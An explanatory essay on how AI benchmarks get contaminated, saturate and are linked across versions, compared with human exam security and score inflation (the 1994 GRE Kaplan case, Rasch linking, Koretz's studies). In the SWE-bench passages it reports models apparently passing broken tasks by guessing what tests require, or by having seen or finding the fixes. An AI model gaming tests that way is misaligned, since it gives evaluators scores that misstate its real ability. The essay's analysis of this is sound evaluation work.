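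Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all open, with a better method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 showed a significant change. With just 100 templates, the test could easily miss small effects in the other 12, but a drop across all models now looks much less certain.

They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 44 and 58 scores about 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 scores about 5.4. After they adjusted for number size, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. Number size was a radical for some models, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep it about the same.

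Długosz and colleagues then had the eight models write short Python programs, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. For phi-2, a small model, the drop on the new questions also disappeared, which suggests that arithmetic errors had caused it. The only explanation they could find for the drop in two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, was that the models were repeating patterns from training.

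The biggest drops came from the irrelevant remarks. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 repeat of this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the original questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones with remarks written by Opus. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the remarks and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

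Many of the rejected remarks were ambiguous. One said that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers, which a careful reader might well take into account in the total. But a model acting as judge may keep only the remarks that models find easy to ignore. A second model kept 36% of the questions, compared with the first model's 12%, and often disagreed about which ones to keep, although the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges, and human scores on the same questions, would provide better evidence.

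### Changed rules and invented rules

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it, so practice on similar problems still helps. A more demanding approach is to change the rules of a familiar task. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in 2023 using what they called counterfactual tasks, such as addition in base 9. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. Models of the time did much worse under the changed rules.

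In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles that used shuffled alphabets. If the alphabet begins m, t, r, q, d, h, b and "mtrq" changes to "mtrd", then "rqdh" should change to "rqdb", because the last letter moves one place forward. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

A model might fail such a task because it never understood the new rule, so both teams included simpler questions to check this, such as which letter comes next in the shuffled alphabet. If a model passes the check, its failure on the main task is more informative, but it could still come from the extra effort of applying an unfamiliar rule many times, just as most people find base 9 harder than base 10.

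Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote or adapted 125 sets of rules for *KOR-Bench*, with ten questions on each. An item of this kind might define a new operation, a ※ b = 2a + b², and ask for (1 ※ 2) ※ 3. The part in brackets is 2 + 4 = 6, so the answer is 12 + 9 = 21. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 72.9% overall and GPT-4o scored 58.0%. The gap was largest on ciphers, where o1-preview scored 82.8% and GPT-4o scored 42.8%.

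All the scores are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the design's strengths and weaknesses still apply. Each question includes its rules, so models don't have to know them in advance. This also means the benchmark tests how well a model applies rules, not whether it can discover them, much as Raven's would if people were told the rules before the test.

Some of the material is also not entirely new. The ciphers and puzzles are adapted from public websites, and one category is set in the worlds of existing films, television series, anime and games. The models' training data probably covered many of these works. Both o1-preview and GPT-4o scored about 92% in that category, and even a model with 3.8 billion parameters scored 82.4%.

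### Languages in disguise

Puzzles from linguistics competitions test reasoning by having contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences, then translate new ones. They may be less suitable for testing a language model's reasoning, because the model could already be familiar with the language.

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disguised the languages in 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles by swapping their letters. Each puzzle had up to six disguised versions, which gave 6,995 questions including the originals.

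The letter swaps have to preserve the grammatical patterns. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel before it: -siz after e or i, and -suz after o or u. "Ev" means house and "evsiz" means homeless, while "su" means water and "susuz" means waterless. We can exchange e with o and i with u, because e and i still share one ending and o and u share the other. If we also replace s with k, z with t and v with m, the words become "om", "omkut", "ki" and "kikit". A solver can still find the pattern, but knowing Turkish no longer helps. Exchanging only e and o would break up these pairs and could make the puzzle unsolvable, so experts wrote separate swapping rules for every puzzle.

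The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 scored highest. Khouja and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models' knowledge of the languages, and they found larger drops for languages with more text available to train on.

### Separating lost memory from added difficulty

A drop like this does not prove that a model had memorized anything, because a disguise can make an item harder as well as removing the advantage of prior exposure. Language models read text in chunks learned from ordinary writing, so a strange spelling may be harder for them to process even if they have never seen the puzzle or the language.

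One useful control is to disguise some puzzles that the model cannot have seen. Suppose a model gets these results, with numbers invented for the example:

| | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| New, unpublished puzzles | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

If the two sets are equally hard, about 8 points of the drop on published puzzles come from the model having seen them before. The other 12 must have another cause, since the model can't have memorized unpublished puzzles. The model may know the language, or the disguised text may be harder to read.

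Khouja and colleagues ran this check with puzzles from the 2025 competition before its organisers published them. Disguising the languages still lowered scores, so memory of the puzzles cannot fully explain the drop.

In a trial to estimate the added difficulty, 172 people each received either an original or a disguised puzzle at random. They did 5.7% worse on the disguised ones. If models find the spellings about as awkward as people do, a good part of the models' 11-point drop could be unrelated to prior exposure. The comparison is rough because the trial used only six fairly easy puzzles. Two medallists from the international competition also checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

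A third control removes the information needed to solve the puzzle, as in the tests of RAVEN's answer choices. Without that information, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. This is good evidence that the disguise stops the model from using what it already knows of the language, which a drop in the total score alone cannot show.

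*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) refines this idea by deleting individual examples from linguistics puzzles and recording which questions depend on them. If a model still answers a question correctly after losing an example it needed, it was either lucky or using outside knowledge. The puzzle keeps its normal spelling, so the test avoids the difficulty that altered spelling would add.

The maths studies suggest controls for other kinds of change. If the numbers change, an evaluator can match their size or let a program do the arithmetic. If the rules change, the evaluator can check that the model understands the new ones. People's scores on both versions are useful in every case, but they are not enough on their own, because a feature that is incidental for a person may be a radical for a model.

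### Training on a public generator

A generator solves the problem of leaked answers, but anyone with the program can also use it to make training data. Reasoning Gym, released in 2025, is a public library of more than 100 generators for puzzles, maths and other tasks. Its developers built it to train models as well as test them. Each task comes with a program that checks the answers, so a model can practise on as many new problems as its developer can afford.

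Even people's scores on generated items can depend heavily on practice, in which case the test measures familiarity at least as much as reasoning. Yang and Kunda describe a trial in which people without prior experience failed almost all of the 18 PGM items, while experienced people scored above 80%.

Systems trained on RAVEN can learn a narrow skill. Odouard and Mitchell trained two systems on 30,000 items. Both systems judged each answer separately, so they could not use the majority trick. They scored 73% and 89% on new items from the same generator. Odouard and Mitchell then hand-wrote 210 items about things staying the same and 80 about things increasing or decreasing. The systems had met both concepts in training, but their accuracy fell to between 44% and 68%. In one item that both systems got wrong, the inner shape in every cell matched the outer one. The new items were meant to be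 easy for people, but nobody had tested them on people, so some of the drop could be due to added difficulty.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, kept particular combinations of rule and feature out of the training data. In one version, colour stayed constant along each row during training but followed the other rules in the test. The systems had already been trained on those rules applied to size, shape and position. One of the best systems, DRNet, scored 90.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN items. Its score fell to 77.5% when the held-back feature was position, 70.0% for colour, 54.3% for size and 44.3% for shape. When two features were held back, it scored between 29.5% and 38.3%.

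Part of this drop may also come from the test items being harder. The held-back feature always changes in these items, so on average they have more changing features to track than ordinary ones. A fairer comparison would give the same items to a system trained on every combination. The networks tested are small and built for matrix puzzles, and a modern language model might transfer what it learned more easily.

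There is little evidence on this for language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 maths problems generated from 50 templates with one extra clause. It did slightly better on other templates of that kind but worse on problems with two extra clauses. This was only one small model in 2024. The much larger gains from practising maths problems, described earlier, show that training can help with new questions.

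An evaluator who releases a generator can keep some of its rules, or some combinations of rules and features, private. These would work like the new rule proposed earlier for secret matrix items. They would eventually need replacing, since models could learn them from the test items if those leaked.

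## Keeping items secret, replacing them and linking old scores to new

A new test question becomes less useful as people who have taken the test remember it and tell others. Organisations that run large exams therefore keep their questions secret, limit how many people see each one, and write replacements. Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare, because 70% on this year's questions may take more or less ability than 70% on last year's.

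AI evaluators have borrowed most of these methods, but the company whose model takes the test often runs the computers used for it, so it can see every question.

### The 1994 GRE case

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an entrance exam for American graduate schools, run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Everyone took the paper version on a few fixed dates, so a remembered question was of little use afterwards. In the early 1990s ETS added a computerised version that people could take on many days. According to Deseret News (1994), 100,000 of that year's 420,000 candidates were expected to use it.

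With so many test dates, ETS had to reuse questions. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, set out to show how easy this made cheating. In the second half of 1994 it sent 22 employees to take the test and memorise what they could. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* reports that they took it in nine cities. The employees pooled what they remembered, and Kaplan showed ETS parts of 200 questions, according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing.

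A Kaplan spokeswoman claimed that anyone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions. ETS's representative replied in The Daily Pennsylvanian (1995) that there was "no chance" of cheating this way, because the question pools were so large. But ETS had suspended the computerised test for a week in late December and promised more pools and hundreds of extra questions. FairTest reports that ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later admitted in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

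ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. In a 1997 opinion in the case, Chief Judge J. Frederick Motz wrote that Kaplan had proved its point that ETS reused questions often enough for people to memorise them and pass them on. The two sides settled in January 1998. Viadero (1998) reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

### Limiting how often an item appears

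The computerised GRE was adaptive, which made the overlap worse. An adaptive test estimates a person's ability after each answer and then picks the question that would reveal most about someone at that level. Some questions are more informative than others, so the computer keeps choosing them. Everyone also starts from the same estimate, and people of similar ability tend to get similar sequences of questions.

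The best-known remedy is a method that J. B. Sympson and Rebecca Hetter devised for US military tests in 1985. It separates selecting a question from actually giving it to someone:

P(administered) = P(administered | selected) × P(selected)

The test designer sets a ceiling on the share of test-takers who see any one item, say 0.2. Suppose the computer would select a certain item for half of them. The designer then sets the item's chance of being shown once selected at 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. When the computer selects the item, it draws a random number and shows the item with a 40% chance. Otherwise it moves on to the next best item. Among 100,000 test-takers, 20,000 now see the item instead of 50,000. An item that the computer selects for only 10% of test-takers needs no restriction.

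Holding back one item makes the computer choose others more often. Designers therefore simulate thousands of test-takers and adjust the probabilities until every item stays below the ceiling.

A lower ceiling on exposure rates requires a bigger pool of questions. If everyone answers 30 questions, the exposure rates of all the questions in the pool must add up to 30, so a ceiling of 0.2 needs at least 150 questions and a ceiling of 0.02 needs at least 1,500. Writing and trying out that many questions is expensive, which is one reason test designers were interested in automatic item generation.

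Even a strict ceiling on exposure rates would have done little to stop Kaplan. If 22 people take a test independently, the chance that at least one of them sees an item with an exposure rate of 0.2 is 1 − 0.8²², or over 99%. With a rate of 0.02, it is still 36%. Exposure control makes comparing notes less useful for two friends, but an organised group can still collect most of a pool, so testing bodies also need to retire whole pools and bring in new ones. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* says that test-makers promised larger pools and faster changes after the Kaplan affair, but that outsiders could not confirm this.

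### Linking scores from two forms

When the questions change, testers usually keep scores comparable with an item response model, a formula that gives the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance.

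The ability scale has no natural zero. Testers often set zero at the average ability of the people they tested, but this year's group may be more able on average than last year's. To line up the two scales, they include some of last year's questions, called anchor items, in this year's test.

Here is an example with invented numbers. For simplicity, all the anchor items are equally difficult, and so are all the other items on each form.

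| | Difficulty in last year's analysis | Difficulty in this year's analysis | This year's, moved to last year's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Other items on that year's form | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The anchor items came out 0.4 easier this year. Since the items are the same, this year's test-takers must be better by 0.4 on average. Adding 0.4 to every number from this year's analysis puts both years on one scale, where this year's new items are 0.7 harder than last year's.

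Now suppose Ana got 70% of the non-anchor items right last year and Ben got 60% right this year. Ana's ability is 0.85 above last year's difficulty of 0, because the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 is 0.85. By the same calculation, Ben is 0.41 above this year's difficulty of 0.7, so his ability is 1.11, which is higher than Ana's despite his lower percentage.

Linking scores through anchor items works only if those items are as difficult as they were the year before for people of the same ability. The two test forms must also measure the same thing. If this year's maths test has much longer word problems than last year's, no set of anchors can separate a change in maths ability from a change in reading ability.

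### Harder forms and new norms for Raven's tests

Raven's matrices needed new items partly because people were reaching the top score. John Raven wrote the Advanced Progressive Matrices in the 1940s because the Standard version could not separate the most able adults. Average scores then kept rising (the Flynn effect), and by the 1990s many young people were near the top of the Standard version. The Standard Progressive Matrices Plus added harder items in 1998. Parallel versions of the Standard and Coloured tests came out at about the same time because the old answers had become too well known. Each new item was meant to match an old one in difficulty.

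New norms are a cheaper response to rising scores, but they do not fix a ceiling effect. If a tenth of the new sample gets nearly every item right, the new norms cannot show who in that tenth is best.

Raven's 2, which Pearson published in 2018, combines the older versions and has new norms. Its digital form draws items from a bank, so two people can see different ones. The designers need to know the difficulty of every item in the bank, because otherwise a person could score lower just by drawing harder items.

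### Hidden, dated and marked items in AI benchmarks

The simplest AI counterpart of a secret exam is a held-out set, which the benchmark's owner keeps from the public and uses only for scoring. ARC-AGI's private puzzles are one example. A held-out set keeps the answers out of the web text that developers collect to train models, but outsiders cannot check the questions. Wohnig and colleagues add that private benchmarks put one organisation in charge of access, updates and scoring, which makes scientists dependent on its funding and goodwill.

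Another approach is to publish items and keep replacing them. LiveBench updates its questions monthly and makes them public after the evaluation. Wohnig and colleagues credit it with slowing leaks but point out that it depends on a single team continuing to maintain it.

LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench showed that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from September 2023 onwards, while scores for OpenAI's models were steadier. The comparison matters because a drop by every model could simply mean that the contests had become harder. Even recent problems may not be novel, because contest writers reuse old ideas.

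Benchmark authors can also mark their files with a canary string, which is a long random string of characters, and ask developers to remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on material that contained it. OpenAI recommends "strict adherence" to these markers and password protection for published test files.

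Canary strings work only if developers filter their training data for them, and they fail when somebody copies the questions to another website without the string. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, carried a canary string, yet OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data.

The way evaluators choose replacement questions can make a test unfair even if no questions leak. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five models had failed. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of all possible questions, but not the same half. If the test contains only questions that A failed, A scores zero and B looks far better. A rolling benchmark that always adds questions the current leader gets wrong would have a milder form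 of the same bias.

The most ambitious proposal, PeerBench by Wohnig and colleagues, would make AI tests more like proctored exams. Every model would run in the same sealed environment on questions kept secret until the test begins. The organisers would publish a "hash" of the questions beforehand, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word, so that they could later prove they had not changed the test. Each round, they would retire a fixed share of the questions and release them for research.

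Sealing works well when developers will hand over the whole system, as they do in the ARC Prize competition. The companies with the strongest models usually won't, because the parameters are very valuable. For those models, a sealed test would require the company's cooperation or a trusted third party with secure hardware.

### What the companies can see

Without a sealed environment, the company receives every question, just as Kaplan would have if every GRE candidate had worked for it. The company does not see the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers. It may promise not to store the questions or train on them, but evaluators can do little to check. Giving each model a different random sample from a large bank would limit how many questions one test exposes, but a company that releases ten models a year would still see much of the bank.

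A company's interface can also interfere with the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble evaluators had when safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked some requests. Evaluators could count a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded that the older model answered in about 8% of tasks, so its result measured a mixture of two models.

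The best-known dispute about access concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported a record score on it with o3. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. As a check, Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems.

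There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Still, a company can benefit from access without training on the problems, by using the benchmark to choose between training methods. The arrangement was also unfair to readers, who thought FrontierMath was an independent secret test even though one of the competitors had most of the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Access to the problems probably isn't the main reason, since the model has also helped solve long-open mathematics problems, which had no answer key. The lack of an answer key also makes those solutions more convincing than the benchmark score.

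### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark and the code its problems came from were public. OpenAI had found that some tests were faulty and that some models could recite the published fixes. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

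Most of the faults came from using tests that programmers had written for another purpose. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct solution does not need. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the problem, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things outside the problem description. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed together.

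These faults remained even though three experts had checked each candidate problem before OpenAI chose the 500 for the benchmark in 2024. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the share of faulty problems in the rest is probably lower.

The evidence of exposure is strong, but it does not show how many points exposure added to the models' scores. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix for each problem and 15 attempts to get the other models to reproduce it. In the worst cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The results show what a model can recall under persistent questioning, but the same model might not recall the fix in an ordinary test.

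Models can also find answers during a test, and keeping items out of the training data does not prevent this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that the code for each problem comes with its history, and that the later part of the history contains the human solution. Epoch deletes that part and blocks internet access.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, having found less contamination on it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

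A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. Reviewers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. A model that passed all of those tasks and every sound one, but failed the other broken tasks, would score about 79%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass a few of the unreasonable tasks. It is more likely that models passed quite a number of unreasonable tasks, either by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the code.

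### How fast benchmarks saturate

SWE-Bench Pro saturated unusually quickly. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Akhtar and colleagues found that, in their sample, 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The increase with age was not statistically significant, and it is less striking than the high figure for new benchmarks.

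Their count depends on how they measured saturation. They took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divided it by the gap's standard error, roughly the size of difference one would expect from chance. Calling the result R, they calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to separate. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or above.

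Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%. The usual standard error of that gap is about 2 points, which makes R about 1 and the index 0.36. But Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. This treats 500 questions as about 22. The standard error rises to 9.4 points and the index to 0.96, which they class as very high saturation.

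They tested this choice and found that using the full number of questions barely changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% stayed in the same band. So the index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the finding that about half are saturated should not carry much weight.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Larger test sets were less saturated, but this is partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but they were also newer on average. Multiple-choice and open-answer benchmarks did not differ meaningfully.

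More surprisingly, private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence. They are probably right, because practice on similar tasks can help a lot and models are becoming more capable. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from scoring well because they have seen the items, and a model can still reach 100% without having seen them.

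Saturation is good news if the benchmark is sound and the models have mastered the task, but evaluators then need a way to keep measuring when they move to a harder test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written with funding from Google DeepMind, describes the method. Its data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The current index uses 41 benchmarks.

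Epoch AI uses a formula close to Rasch's, with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the known scores.

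Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a new model that takes only the second can be placed on the same scale. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the extremes give little information. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

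The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. On November 11, 2026, Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6 Astra next at 169. Later that month GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names these two as the top models on the index. Claude Fable 5 had scored about 162 in June, so a rise of 14 points a year would have put the best score at about 168 by November.

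The formula shows why a lead like this could barely show up on a single saturated benchmark. Epoch gives ARC-AGI and another benchmark, WeirdML, the same difficulty, 145.4, but a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. With those values, models at 169 and 174 should score 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and about 87% and 91% on WeirdML.

A model's score can change even when the model has not, because each new result causes all the scores to be recalculated. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and its score rose to 169 in the November newsletter. The model's own new results may explain some of the rise. Epoch's published uncertainty ranges for the leading models are about six points wide, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

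The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but use the assumption because it is simple. It fits most benchmarks fairly well, but they found that Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test with images. Lee similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so the overall ranking would have misled anyone choosing a model for programming.

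The method is also weak on new benchmarks. When hardly any model can do well on a benchmark, its scores all sit on the flat bottom of the curve, where very different difficulty estimates fit them about equally well. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### Contaminated anchors

Linking can spread the effects of a leak to people who had nothing to do with it. In the example with Ana and Ben, suppose this year's candidates had seen the anchor items in advance, so that the items came out at −1.0 instead of −0.4. The tester would conclude that this year's group was better by 1.0 and add that amount to every result. Ben's ability would come out as 1.71 instead of 1.11, even if he had never seen a leaked question. The tester would then expect him to succeed 65% of the time on an item where his real chance is 50%.

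Testing bodies guard against this by dropping any anchor that has become easier relative to the others. This catches a leak of a few items, but it misses a leak that affects all the anchors about equally, because their relative difficulty stays the same. Jensen's item checks likewise miss a disadvantage across a whole test.

In the Epoch index, benchmarks run on both older and newer models take the place of anchor items. If all recent models have trained on one of those benchmarks, their estimated capabilities go up. A new, clean benchmark on which they do badly then looks harder than it is, and the capability of a later model that does well on it is overestimated.

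The error is larger on benchmarks with a lower slope. If exposure raises a model's score from 50% to 65% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the increase corresponds to about 3 extra index points. With a slope of 0.08, the same increase corresponds to nearly 8. Using dozens of benchmarks reduces the effect of a leak in one, but it does not help when a developer prepares for many at once. Epoch AI accepts that such preparation can lead it to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

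AI evaluators have an advantage over people who test humans, because a model with fixed parameters stays the same from one year to the next, while a person who took last year's exam will have learned things since. An evaluator can therefore write entirely new items, give them in secret to both old and new models, and use the old models' results to link the new scores to the old ones. The old models cannot have trained on questions written after their training ended, and the evaluator does not need to reuse old anchor items, which might have leaked.

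Open-weight models are the best choice for this, because companies change and withdraw the models they run on their own servers. The evaluator also has to keep the harness the same. The old models must be good enough to answer some of the new questions, because the evaluator can't tell how hard the new test is from a model that scores zero. As models improve, the evaluator would have to add newer ones while the oldest can still answer a few questions.

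## Teaching to the test and measuring how much it inflates scores

New questions and sealed files stop test-takers from memorising answers, but not from preparing for the test. How hard they prepare depends largely on what a good score is worth to them.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell described in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure they will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid the contractors according to the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught them the answers to particular questions on the final test.

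Most preparation is less crude than that, and much of it is honest teaching. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. It can occur even on a test that worked well when little depended on the results. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses the argument that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes use is not enough to justify using the test to hold schools accountable.

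### Reallocation and coaching

Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, is a leading expert on how score inflation happens. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) starts from the fact that a test only samples a subject. Each skill has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that skill changes, and an inference weight, which is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Teachers can inflate scores when they can predict how the two weights differ.

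One way teaching to the test inflates scores is reallocation, which means moving teaching time towards tested content. Suppose a maths course has four equally important topics, the test always covers the same two, and pupils have mastered half of each topic. Their teacher then spends more time on the tested topics, where mastery rises to 70%, and less on the others, where it falls to 40%. The test score rises from 50% to 70%, but mastery of the whole course rises only from 50% to 55%. So 15 of the 20 points gained are inflation, even though the pupils learned the material behind every extra correct answer.

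Coaching exploits details of the test that don't matter outside it. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one preparation book for a Massachusetts exam told students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student can then answer the question without understanding the theorem. Coaching can also exploit scoring rules. One teacher said of the marking guides for written answers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

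Reallocation leaves scores accurate for the tested topics but makes them a poor guide to the rest of the subject. Coaching makes scores misleading even for the tested topics. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the test to the official curriculum doesn't solve either problem, because teachers can still neglect the parts of the curriculum that the test leaves out.

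### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district that had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) to another (Test B). In 1990, four years after the district last used Test C, they gave it to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

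| Year and test | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, Test C, its last year in use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, Test B, its first year in use | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, Test B, its fourth year in use | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Maths scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, then recovered. On the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those in 1986, though someone following only the official results could have thought the two groups were equally good at maths. When the researchers used norms from about the same time for both tests, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

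Reading scores fell when the new test arrived and barely recovered, so by 1990 the two tests gave similar results for the median school. Pupils still did worse on Test C than the 1986 pupils had, but only maths showed the familiar pattern of a fall and a recovery.

The children might not have tried very hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. Their scores were within one month of the official scores. Low motivation therefore probably wasn't a large problem, though the extra practice could have hidden some of its effect.

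The parallel-form result is also the most useful one here for AI evaluation. Scores showed almost no inflation when checked against new questions in the usual style, but a lot when checked against a different test of the same subject. The teachers had apparently prepared pupils for what the two forms of Test B had in common, so an evaluator who checked only with new questions of the same type would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

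Koretz and colleagues also wrote a new test that matched Test B in content but included open-ended questions. They expected these questions to be harder, so they gave both tests to pupils in two other districts that did not use Test B for accountability. Those pupils' results showed how well a child who had not been prepared for Test B should do on the new test. Even after adjusting for the difference in difficulty, the district's pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in maths on the new test than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading.

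*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, argues that the evidence is thin and notes that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests. This is fair, since nobody else can recheck the results. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as a political risk, and one district withdrew weeks before testing. Later research on named state tests has made the general finding much harder to dismiss.

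### Subtracting one gain from another

Researchers usually measure inflation with an audit test, a second test of roughly the same ability that nobody has a strong reason to prepare for:

inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test

The two tests have different scales, so researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. In the 1990s, for example, Texas used its own test to judge schools and to decide who could graduate, and the rapid rise in scores became known as the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared this rise with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools.

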